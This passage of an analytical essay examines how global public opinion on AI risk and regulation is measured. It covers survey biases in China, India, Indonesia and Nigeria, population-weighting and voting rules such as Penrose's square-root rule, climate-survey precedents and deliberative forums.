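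$$46\% \times 80\% \approx 37\% \text{ in India}, \qquad 54\% \times 77\% \approx 42\% \text{ in Indonesia}.$$

Using these figures in the earlier calculation, with every other country unchanged, lowers the weighted result from 70 to about 56 percent. The new calculation assumes that people who have merely heard of AI are as keen as affluent users, which biases the result upward. It also uses awareness figures from 2025, which biases the result downward because more people had heard of AI by the time Ipsos did its survey.

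### Agreeing with the statement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, perhaps from politeness or because it takes less thought than disagreeing. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. In an American experiment in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser read one random group the statement that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent agreed. They read another group the reverse, that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57 percent agreed. Since the groups were alike, at least 17 percent of people would apparently have agreed with both statements.

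Acquiescence could affect responses to the Ipsos statement, but not to Pew's question, which asks respondents to choose among three descriptions of their own feelings. In India, majorities agreed with nearly every statement Ipsos gave them, including that AI excited them and that it made them nervous. Eighty percent trusted AI not to discriminate, and 67 percent said they used AI tools even when they didn't fully trust them. These answers don't strictly contradict one another, and people who use AI every day may well have mixed views of it, but acquiescence would produce the same pattern.

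Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, would push the Ipsos result up, though probably not far enough to create the whole majority. If 17 percent of people in every country agreed only out of habit, subtracting them would lower the weighted result from 70 to 53 percent. The effect in India could be smaller, because researchers often find the habit strongest among people with little schooling, few of whom took part. It could be larger in places where contradicting a stranger seems rude. Ipsos could test for this by asking half of its respondents whether they agree that AI products have more drawbacks than benefits. If 80 percent of Indians agreed with that too, the original figure would be very weak evidence of their opinion.

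### Hidden views in China

In China, people may have clear opinions but prefer not to share them. Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton University, reviews the evidence in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025). He has readers imagine a stranger at the door who asks whether they trust the Communist Party and writes down the answer. Online, respondents don't know whether the government can see what they type. Truex has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer, but people may still not feel safe answering candidly.

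Besides fear, respondents' desire to give the expected answer is a reason for caution. The economist Yasheng Huang, whom Truex quotes, has found that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the standard answer. On AI, that answer isn't hard to guess, because the government promotes the technology heavily.

Researchers try to measure hidden views with list experiments. They split people at random into two groups and ask each person only how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. One group sees a few harmless statements. The other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as supporting the country's leader. If the first group averages 1.8 true statements and the second 2.5, then about 70 percent of people must support the leader:

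$$2.5 - 1.8 = 0.7.$$

Nobody reveals their individual view, so people have less reason to hide what they think. However, random differences in how people answer the harmless statements make the estimate less precise.

Estimates of how much people in China hide their political views in surveys vary a great deal. Truex describes a study by Carter, Carter and Schick in which support for Xi Jinping was about 95 percent when researchers asked directly and only 65 to 70 percent in a list experiment. Robinson and Tannenberg found that about a quarter of respondents to an online survey censored themselves. Other studies using similar techniques found a much smaller gap or none. Truex thinks that surveys almost certainly overstate support for the party but that its support is still broad. He notes that nobody has yet combined a good technique for sensitive questions with a good national sample.

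Some people hide their views by not answering. Truex and a doctoral student, Xiaoxiao Shen, estimate that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens don't feel comfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys. Women and people who are older, less educated or registered as rural residents decline to answer more often. Members of online panels tend to be younger, more urban and more educated than the population, and more often belong to the Communist Party. Some take surveys for money and rush through them. Pollsters can give extra weight to the few older villagers in a panel, but weighting can't correct for groups that are missing altogether, and Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs.

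All of this would make China look more favourable to AI than it is. The size of the effect is much harder to judge, because the experiments tested support for the party and its leader. Saying that AI products have more drawbacks than benefits is far less dangerous than criticising Xi Jinping, since it isn't obviously an attack on the government. A question about whether the state should slow down AI development would be more sensitive, because it invites people to disagree with official policy.

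In an extreme case, Ipsos' 85 percent for China would be inflated by 25 to 30 points, as much as support for Xi was in the list experiment by Carter, Carter and Schick. That alone would lower the weighted Ipsos result from 70 percent to about 62 or 63 percent. Also correcting for Indians and Indonesians who hadn't heard of AI would lower it to between 47 and 49 percent, just short of a majority. With both corrections, the majority would disappear at an inflation of 20 points in China, while an inflation of 10 points would leave the result at about 53 percent.

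## What people in populous countries say about severe AI risk and regulation

Even if the Ipsos majority remained after every correction, it would only be a majority in favour of AI products. Pollsters have rarely asked people in China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria whether they accept a risk of catastrophe.

### The missing question about extinction

No pollster appears to have published how many people in India, Indonesia or Nigeria think AI could wipe out humanity or escape human control, or how many would accept that risk. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence covered only Americans. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) calls the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI.

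The World Values Survey asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and its latest round includes Indonesia and Nigeria but not India or China. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. It sorts people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI, and finds that between 49 and 62 percent of each group judged AI favourably. The best predictor of a favourable answer was optimism about science and technology in general. A respondent who calls AI good for humanity may therefore be expressing faith in science, without having considered any chance of disaster.

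The consultancy Public First came closer to measuring fear of catastrophe in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June 2026. The poll covered India, Indonesia and Nigeria but not China (Chen 2026, *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control."

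Zhang and Johnson give no national figures for that fear, so it could be mostly American and Canadian, or just as common in Nigeria. They rank countries by the share of people who think AI will make society better minus the share who think it will make society worse. Nigeria ranked highest, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, while the United States and Canada were the most negative. People in high-ranking countries could still fear losing control of AI.

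One large survey did ask people in India and China about existential risk. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults online in India, China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan between June and August 2024. Respondents rated their concern about seven risks and then ranked their top three. Autonomous weapons and job losses led across the six countries combined, with existential risk around the middle. These results show how concern about existential risk compares with other worries, but they don't explain why. Someone might rank it low because they think it is unlikely, think nothing can be done about it, or have a more immediate problem, such as having just lost their job.

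### Young people's views of the dangers

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published in May 2026, shows the sharpest contrast between China and India. The research firm surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025. It asked them to rate possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", from very serious to not at all serious. Among Gen Z, roughly people born since the late 1990s, 40 percent in both India and the United States called the dangers very serious, compared with 39 percent in Indonesia, 28 percent in Nigeria and 13 percent in China.

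If GlobeScan surveyed about 970 people in each market and a fifth of them were Gen Z, each country's Gen Z figure is based on about 200 people, with a margin of error of about 7 points for results near 40 percent. The 27-point gap between India and China is far too big to be chance, but the 12-point gap between India and Nigeria is less certain.

A larger problem is that respondents could take "dangers" to mean anything. GlobeScan connects young people's concern mainly with jobs and economic opportunity. People in some countries also choose the strongest answer on a scale more readily than people in others, so young Indians might call most global problems very serious. Comparing their answers on AI with those on climate change, for example, would help show whether AI worries them more than other problems do.

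Richer countries are not consistently more worried about AI than poorer ones. Lippert reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, but Kenya and South Africa are near the top of the GlobeScan ranking, and France, Sweden and Japan are near the bottom.

The Indian figure is easier to understand alongside the Ipsos results. Of the 63 percent of Indian respondents who said AI made them nervous, at least two in three were also excited about it. Age may be a factor. Across 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous, at 52 percent, and also the most likely to be excited, at 56 percent. Young workers may hope AI will raise their pay and also fear that it will take their jobs.

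Enthusiasm for AI in India is therefore poor evidence that Indians are indifferent to its dangers. Their nervousness doesn't show that they would refuse the risk either, because people often go ahead with things that make them nervous.

### Students at two elite Chinese universities

The most detailed answers about extinction come from students in Beijing. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, the two most prestigious in China. They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each a small sum.

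| Statement or proposal | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |
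| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 14% | 61% |

Americans were much more alarmed than the students. In 2023 YouGov polling that Corvino and Li cite, around 60 percent of Americans supported a pause, and 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. The comparison on extinction is rough, because YouGov asked how likely it was, while the students were asked how worried they were about a threat to the human race.

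Support for slowing AI down is not a reliable sign that someone fears extinction. Twice as many students supported a pause as thought AI could threaten humanity, so at least 18 percent of students wanted a pause without agreeing that the threat exists. They may have worried about surveillance or jobs.

The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had put AI last in a similar poll, so this ranking doesn't show that the Chinese students were unusually calm about AI. When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The two answers are compatible, because a student can think AI is unlikely to kill everyone and still regard that as the worst thing it could do.

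The elite students surveyed don't represent the Chinese public, because they are far better educated than most Chinese people and have unusually good prospects in an economy built on AI. They also had to give an account name on the messaging app WeChat to get paid, which may have made some cautious in their answers. Corvino and Li acknowledge that the strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches the government's position. The survey is more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since then.

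A survey by the Beijing-based Center for Long-Term AI gives some support to the pause result. In its Chinese sample, 27 percent supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 6 percent supported a pause on all research into large AI models. Respondents seemed much keener on supervising AI than on stopping it, with 91 percent wanting mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services.

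### Choosing between packages of rules

Nearly everyone supports regulation when a poll question mentions no trade-offs, so asking people to choose between competing aims is more informative. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did this in an online survey in December 2025 of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

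The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare packages whose features vary at random. Each package of rules aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally, making eight possible packages. Respondents saw two at a time, chose one, and rated both. They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short account of the benefits and risks in each area.

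Because the features were random, the researchers could measure how much each one mattered by comparing how often people chose packages with and without it. Across all seven countries, safety beat innovation by 12 points, or about 56 percent to 44. That understates the preference. In about 43 percent of pairs both packages had the same aim, so the choice revealed nothing about safety. If $w$ is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

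$$0.43 \times 50\% + 0.57 \times w = 56\%, \quad \text{so } w \approx 61\%.$$

People preferred safety by roughly three to two. They also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but only about a quarter as strongly.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weakest in China and India. When the samples are weighted to match each country's population, a gap as large as China's would appear about 7 percent of the time even if people had no preference, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff. India's modest preference also narrowly misses that cutoff. Both countries meet it without weighting.

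China and India differed more on who should be in charge. Chinese respondents favoured government over technology firms more strongly than respondents in any other country, and they preferred national rules. Indian respondents had no clear preference between government and firms, but they favoured international rules.

Chinese and Indian respondents also differed on whether AI needs regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was highest in China, at 5.59, and lowest in India, at 4.77, among the seven countries. The Indian answers were about twice as spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.97 compared with 1.00 in China. Most Chinese respondents agreed to some degree, while a fair number of Indians disagreed.

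The Indian data need some care because 53 percent of Indian respondents, the highest share of any country, failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Random clicking pushes results towards an even split, so it could make a real preference for safety look weak. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found that dropping inattentive people made little difference overall. Only 5 percent of the Indian sample had a low level of education, so some respondents were counted as many as 17 times in the weighted results to compensate.

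Undersampling poorer people might bias this result in the opposite direction from the Ipsos result. Across the seven countries, respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did. If that holds in India, a sample with more farm labourers would probably lean further towards safety.

The survey by Gallego and colleagues included a similar experiment about international agreements. The agreements varied in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, how they were enforced and which AI problem they covered. People most strongly preferred agreements with many members. They also liked enforcement and wanted the United Nations to lead the drafting, in China and India as elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the Chinese preference for national rules, since every option was international. Protecting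 personal data was the most popular focus, even though weapons and jobs worried people more.

None of the packages in either experiment would have slowed or stopped the development of more powerful AI. "Safety against AI harms" at work might mean protection from an unfair algorithm that sets people's shifts. People also chose safety without being told its downsides. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a related study in the same six countries, tested arguments about the risks of AI, the downsides of regulation and the alternatives to government rules. In most policy areas, mentioning the downsides of regulation reduced support the most. A farmer in Bihar might favour safety in the abstract but change her mind on hearing that it would delay a medical service she needs.

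### Tolerant of risk or hopeful about benefits

Put together, the results separate countries that look alike when pollsters ask only about benefits.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | Gen Z who call dangers very serious (GlobeScan) | AI requires regulation, 1 to 7 (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Preference for safety over innovation (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 13% | 5.59 | Not clear |
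| India | 80% | 40% | 4.77 | Modest |
| Indonesia | 77% | 39% | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
| Nigeria | Not surveyed | 28% | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
| United States | 38% | 40% | 5.40 | Strong |

The evidence that a public tolerates the risk is strongest in China. Few young people there call the dangers very serious, more elite students oppose a pause than support one, and the wider public doesn't clearly put safety ahead of innovation. But most of the students don't believe AI threatens humanity, so their views on a pause don't show that they would accept the risk if they thought it was real.

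Chinese confidence in AI may also depend on who controls it. If people are relaxed because they expect their own government to supervise AI firmly, their confidence gives little support to a company in San Francisco that answers to a different government. It would give more support to a Chinese developer, if their trust in that supervision is well founded.

Indians seem hopeful about AI's benefits but unwilling to tolerate its dangers. Young Indians are as likely as young Americans to call the dangers very serious, and Indian respondents lean slightly towards safety. But Indians were the least convinced of the seven publics that AI needs regulation, so critics of AI developers can't claim their support. "Optimistic Asia" therefore includes two countries of about 1.4 billion people each, China, where people seem largely unworried, and India, where hope and worry are both common.

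Public opinion in Indonesia resembles that in India, though the evidence is thinner. Stanford HAI describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, yet young Indonesians are three times as likely as young Chinese people to call the dangers very serious. Nigerians are also hopeful, and they are less alarmed than Indians, but it is not known how they would answer a question about slowing AI down.

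## How the method of counting changes the result

Even if pollsters knew exactly what people in each country thought about catastrophe risk, someone would still have to decide what it means for "the world" to accept the risk. It could mean that most people accept it or that most countries do. Under a stricter definition, a large enough minority, or even a single government, could refuse for everyone.

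### Counting people or counting countries

A population-weighted result follows the rule of one person, one vote. This rule has the most direct justification, because everyone bears the danger and so has an equal right to decide.

The rule does not specify who gets a vote. In Nigeria 41 percent of people are under 15, compared with 15 percent in China, according to United Nations estimates for 2025. If only people aged 15 and over count, China's share of the world rises from 17 to 19 percent and Nigeria's falls from 2.9 to 2.2 percent. Children would also die in a catastrophe, and weighting by total population, as in the earlier Ipsos calculation, counts them by using the answers of adults in their country.

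The UN General Assembly gives each country one vote. Small countries have reason to like this, since two very populous countries can't outvote them. A majority also has to include many countries. If 150 countries accepted a risk, it would be hard to attribute the result to one government's propaganda or one culture's optimism, whereas a majority of the world's people could come mostly from a few countries.

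The drawback of giving each country one vote is that people have very unequal influence. An Icelander has more than 3,000 times the say of an Indian. The 97 least populous UN members, a majority of the 193, have about 283 million people in total, slightly fewer than Indonesia. In principle, governments representing 3.4 percent of humanity could accept a risk on behalf of the rest.

In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote, so a country split 51 to 49 casts the same vote as a country split 85 to 15. A country average also gives each country equal weight, but it reflects the share of people in each country who agree.

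### Penrose's square-root rule

A compromise between these two rules weights each country by the square root of its population. Machover (2007) recounts in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* that Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed it for the UN General Assembly in 1946, when many people hoped the UN would become a kind of world government.

Imagine that every country holds a referendum and then casts all its votes in a world assembly for whichever side won at home. A citizen changes the outcome only if her vote decides the referendum and her country's votes decide the assembly. Penrose's argument treats voters as if each were tossing a coin. In a country of $n$ voters, the chance that one vote decides the referendum is then about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. The chance that the country decides the assembly is roughly proportional to its weight $w$, so

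$$\text{a citizen's power} \propto \frac{w}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This comes out equal for everyone if $w$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

India has about 100 times as many people as Rwanda. If everyone voted by tossing a coin, a Rwandan would have about a 1 in 4,800 chance of deciding the national result, and an Indian about a 1 in 48,000 chance. Giving India ten times Rwanda's weight would therefore make the two voters equally powerful, while giving it 100 times the weight would make the Indian voter ten times as powerful.

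According to *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011), square-root weights also minimise the average number of voters who end up on the losing side of an assembly's decision, if it decides by simple majority and every country is large enough.

The weak point is the assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. If 1.46 billion people did so, nearly every Indian referendum would finish within a few thousandths of a percentage point of a tie. Real electorates don't behave like this. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked the theory against American and European elections and found that a voter's chance of being decisive is roughly proportional to $1/n$, not $1/\sqrt{n}$. They conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair and that square-root weights give people in large countries too little influence.

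In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch models countries where people influence one another or share a strong belief, perhaps because of a church, an ideology or someone who dominates the media. In this model, a country's fair weight is proportional to its expected margin, which is the number of people on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. If everyone in India decided by coin toss, the expected margin would be only about 30,000 people. A shared belief makes the margin, and therefore the fair weight, grow in proportion to population. If shared beliefs weaken as countries get bigger, the fair weight can lie anywhere between the square root of the population and the population itself.

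People in the same country seem to share beliefs about AI. In China, where the government promotes AI heavily, 85 percent of the people Ipsos surveyed gave the favourable answer. Treating each person's opinion as an independent coin toss is therefore particularly inappropriate for this subject.

There is also a more basic reason not to use the rule on surveys. Penrose designed it for countries that cast all their votes one way. A survey counts the Indians who didn't agree as well as the 80 percent who did, so anyone can simply add up people across borders. Applying square-root weights to the Ipsos results is still a useful way to see how much the answer depends on China and India. With populations in millions, the calculation is

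$$\frac{37.6 \times 85\% + 38.3 \times 80\% + 16.9 \times 77\% + 18.6 \times 38\% + 183 \times 53\%}{37.6 + 38.3 + 16.9 + 18.6 + 183} \approx 61\%.$$

The first four terms are China, India, Indonesia and the United States. The last term covers the other 28 countries, using the earlier estimate of 53 percent and the sum of the square roots of their populations, which is roughly 183.

| Rule | Combined weight of China and India | Share who see more benefits than drawbacks |
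|---|---|---|
| One country, one vote | 6% | 55% |
| Square root of population | 26% | 61% |
| One person, one vote | 58% | 70% |

The square-root result of 61 percent is less certain than the 70 percent, because square-root weighting gives the other 28 countries most of the weight. If their true figure were between 40 and 65 percent, the result could be from 53 to 68 percent.

All three rules produce a majority from the Ipsos answers. In Pew's data, no answer reaches a majority, whether we count by people or by countries. So under a simple majority rule, the choice between Ipsos and Pew matters more than the choice of weights.

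### Giving more say to people with more at stake

Equal votes seem fair partly because elections usually matter about equally to everyone who votes in them. The philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. They accept equal votes where citizens have comparable stakes. Their principle also gives some power to everyone with a stake, and everyone alive has a stake in catastrophe risk.

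"Humanity" might also include people who aren't alive yet. Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a decision the boundary problem, and *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) raises the representation of future generations alongside it. Pollsters can't survey those generations, and because extinction would prevent them from existing, it isn't clear how to measure their stake.

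People alive today have similar stakes in avoiding a catastrophe. Rich or poor, a person stands to lose her life and probably everyone she loves. A young person would lose more years than an old one, but weighting opinions by years lost would be unfair. A girl born in Nigeria in 2025 can expect to live 55 years and a girl born in Japan 88, so the Japanese girl's opinion would count 60 percent more because she was luckier to begin with.

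People differ far more in how much they stand to gain. An investor in an AI company might become enormously rich, and a patient with an incurable cancer might survive. A healthy pensioner with a comfortable income may gain little, and so may a villager without electricity, because the benefits may never reach the village.

Suppose a community of 100 people votes on a proposal whose risk lowers each person's expected wellbeing by 10 points on some scale. Sixty people expect to gain 5 points from the proposal, and the other 40 expect to gain 40 points. If people vote for their own interests, the proposal loses by 60 to 40. If each vote is instead weighted by the voter's total stake, the expected loss plus the expected gain, the objectors have $60 \times 15 = 900$ votes and the supporters have $40 \times 50 = 2{,}000$, so the proposal passes with 69 percent.

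The supporters win because they have more to gain from endangering their neighbours, which is close to the cost-benefit reasoning Hansson objects to. Weighting votes only by what each person could lose would avoid this, but those losses are so similar that the rule would differ little from one person, one vote.

Angell and Huseby describe two variations in *The All Affected Principle*. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also give more weight to the votes of people who are worse off. On AI, this would give still more influence to poorer countries, where people are often more hopeful. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A mother in Lagos might use most of hers on malaria and schools, while a programmer in San Francisco who worries about AI might use most of hers on that. Nigerians would then have less influence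 over AI than their share of the population would give them, because they had chosen to use their votes on other issues.

### Supermajorities and vetoes for irreversible acts

Many constitutions demand more than a simple majority for decisions that are hard to undo. A two-thirds rule makes sense if each objector stands to lose twice as much as each supporter stands to gain. More generally, if each supporter gains $g$ and each objector loses $l$, total gains exceed total losses only when the share of supporters is above

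$$\frac{l}{l + g}.$$

If objectors stand to lose nine times as much as supporters stand to gain, the threshold is 90 percent.

With a two-thirds threshold, the choice of weights does change whether the Ipsos answers meet it. Weighting by population gives 70 percent, which is above the threshold, while square-root weighting gives 61 percent and the country average is 55 percent. The earlier correction for Indians and Indonesians who had never heard of AI lowers the population-weighted result to about 56 percent, which is also below two-thirds.

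A high threshold has costs. Machover, writing about EU governments voting in their council, notes that raising it makes the council more likely to block something most citizens want. In a union of 27 countries, the chance of passing anything becomes "dangerously small" at a threshold of about 73 percent. Machover considers two-thirds reasonable for some especially important issues, but warns that requiring unanimity threatens paralysis. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing to a proposal, the chance that all would agree is

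$$0.99^{193} \approx 14\%.$$

The result under a supermajority rule also depends on which side needs the supermajority. Just over a third of the world can stop AI development if it needs two-thirds support to go ahead, but the same share can keep it going if a prohibition needs two-thirds. Machover's argument from stability favours the status quo, which in the EU means passing no new law but for AI means that the companies continue development.

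Whether a choice can be reversed is a better guide to how much public support it should need. Since voters can end a pause but can't undo an extinction, it seems reasonable to require more public support for going ahead than for pausing, though less so the longer a pause would last.

### How much of the world four countries make up

China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, where discussion of world opinion on AI tends to centre, had 3.40 billion people in 2025. That was 41 percent of the world population of 8.23 billion, less than a majority. Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan together had 16 percent. The remaining 43 percent, more people than in the four countries, live in the rest of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific.

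Pollsters have asked people in many of the most populous countries very little about AI. Surveys on AI rarely cover Pakistan, Bangladesh or Ethiopia, although Pew included Bangladesh in its 2026 survey. The three countries have 566 million people between them, slightly more than the United States and Brazil combined. Worldometer's *Most populous countries* ranks Pakistan fifth in the world in 2026, one place ahead of Nigeria.

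Because the four countries are less than half the world, a majority of humanity could object to the risk even if most of their people didn't. Let $x$ be the share who object in the four countries and $y$ the share who object everywhere else. A world majority objects when

$$0.413x + 0.587y > 50\%.$$

If 60 percent of everyone else objects, then $x$ only has to be about 36 percent. This result is quite sensitive to the 60 percent figure.

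| Share of everyone else who object | Share needed in the four countries |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 43% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 65% | 29% |
| 70% | 22% |

Each additional percentage point of objection elsewhere lowers the share of objectors needed in the four countries for a world majority by about 1.4 points. If more than 85 percent of people elsewhere objected, they would be a majority of the world's population even if no one in the four countries objected.

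A 60 percent average is harder to reach than someone used to American polls might expect, because rich regions hold only about 27 percent of the people outside the four countries. Even if three quarters of people in those regions objected, about 55 percent of people in places like Pakistan, Egypt and Brazil would also have to object, and no survey has established that they do.

No one has measured $x$ either. The GlobeScan figures for young people give a very rough idea. Weighted by population, about 28 percent of Gen Z in the four countries call the dangers of AI very serious. That would not be enough for a majority if 60 percent of everyone else objected, and would fall just short at 65 percent. But calling a danger very serious isn't the same as refusing it, and older people may think differently.

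If less than half of humanity objected to the risk, that wouldn't prove that most people accept it. Weighted by population, 14 percent of people in Pew's 2025 survey gave no answer. With that many undecided, 45 percent could object and 41 percent accept, and neither side would have a majority.

### Climate surveys as a precedent

Researchers have already measured population-weighted world opinion on climate change, another danger that crosses borders. In *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues published results in 2024 from nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 89 percent of the global population wanted more political action, 86 percent endorsed pro-climate social norms, and 69 percent would give 1 percent of their income. The samples cover 92 percent of the world's people, according to IZA's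 *Global Climate Change Survey*.

Researchers have to give populous countries more weight to report results as shares of the global population. The survey averaged about 1,000 interviews per country. At that number, one Indian respondent would represent about 1.5 million people and one Rwandan about 15,000.

The UNDP ran the Peoples' Climate Vote 2024 with the University of Oxford in 77 countries that hold 87 percent of the world's population, according to UNDP's *The Peoples' Climate Vote 2024* (2024). The first edition, in 2021, reached people through adverts in mobile games. For the second, GeoPoll called random mobile numbers and interviewed more than 73,000 people in 87 languages, according to the University of Oxford's *80% of people worldwide want stronger climate action by governments*.

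UNDP's *80 percent of people globally want stronger climate action by governments* calls its worldwide figures "overall estimates", which its broad coverage made possible. It describes the figures for nine small island states as a population-weighted average. Its headline about "people globally" makes sense only if the worldwide figures are also weighted by population.

Both teams made large claims on this basis. IZA's *Broad majority of global population supports climate action* reported that most of humanity would accept a personal cost to fight climate change, and UNDP's administrator, Achim Steiner, spoke of what "global citizens" want from their leaders. Anyone who accepts these claims can't consistently reject population weights for AI just because they make world opinion look more optimistic.

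The climate majorities are much sturdier than the one for AI products, though. China and India have about 38 percent of the population that Andre and colleagues covered. Even if every person in both countries had demanded more political action, at least

$$\frac{89 - 38}{100 - 38} \approx 82\%$$

of people elsewhere must have demanded it too. The same test gives at least 67 percent for the UNDP's headline result. For the Ipsos answers on AI, it guarantees only 29 percent outside China and India, and the best estimate there is 54 percent.

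Andre and colleagues also asked about a cost, which pollsters have rarely done for AI. People's support was 20 points lower for giving up 1 percent of their income than for asking governments to do more. Support might fall much further if a question about AI mentioned a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The 69 percent figure also measures only what people say they would pay, and a government would still have to pass a tax law to collect 1 percent of everyone's income.

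## What better-informed people might choose

Without a poll asking people in India or Nigeria whether they would accept a stated chance of catastrophe, researchers can only estimate indirectly how they would answer if they knew more. They can teach people about AI and see how their opinions change, or work out how much risk a person should accept given what she stands to gain and lose.

### Forums where people learn about AI

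The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what a cross-section of the public would think given enough time and information. Organisers survey people, let them deliberate, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes substantial net changes of opinion as not uncommon. In the forums on AI, participants get briefing materials with the pros and cons of each proposal, discuss them in small groups by video, and question experts who disagree with one another. A control group takes both surveys without attending, which helps separate the forum's effect from the effect of the month's news.

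The most relevant forum took place in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, organised it with Stanford University. Nearly 900 people took part and 1,033 served as controls, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The participants considered 19 proposals about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants' sense of AI's benefits rose considerably in several countries.

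Indian participants also became more selective. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports results from 271 people who completed the survey after deliberating. Support rose most, by 17.9 percent, for letting users select and update what an AI system remembers about them. Support fell for letting agents act on their own without being open about what they were doing. Participants also answered more factual questions about AI correctly.

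None of the proposals that CDDRL summarises concerns extinction or loss of human control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* mentions superintelligence, but only as a coming development that will make products "deeply empowering." The forum therefore shows how Indians and Nigerians respond to learning about AI agents, but not how they would respond to learning that some developers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

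An earlier Meta forum, held in different countries in October 2023, gives exact figures for overall attitudes. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 people who spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave.

| Country | Change in points | Saw AI's impact as positive before | Saw it as positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
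| United States | +4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Germany | +4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Brazil | +4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |

These figures are changes among participants, without subtracting any change in the control group. Participants heard about AI's flaws too. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, yet people still became more positive about AI. This may be partly because the share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points.

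People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually interested in them. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for the 2023 forum, and about a third said they were interested in taking part. Organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 39 percent of those invited took part. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, but this can't correct for interest in AI. The problem is probably worse in India and Nigeria. Large majorities of participants in the 2024 forum had already used AI, while Pew found a few months later that only 46 percent of Indians had heard even a little about it.

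A third forum, in November 2025, brought together 503 people from India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to those uses if a person had to approve the agent's final action. This is sensible, and people might likewise accept more powerful AI only with safeguards. But approval works for a bank transfer because the user can cancel a mistake before it goes through, and there is no equivalent safeguard for a system that has escaped human control.

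Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another deliberation, held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, which again has little to do with catastrophe risk.

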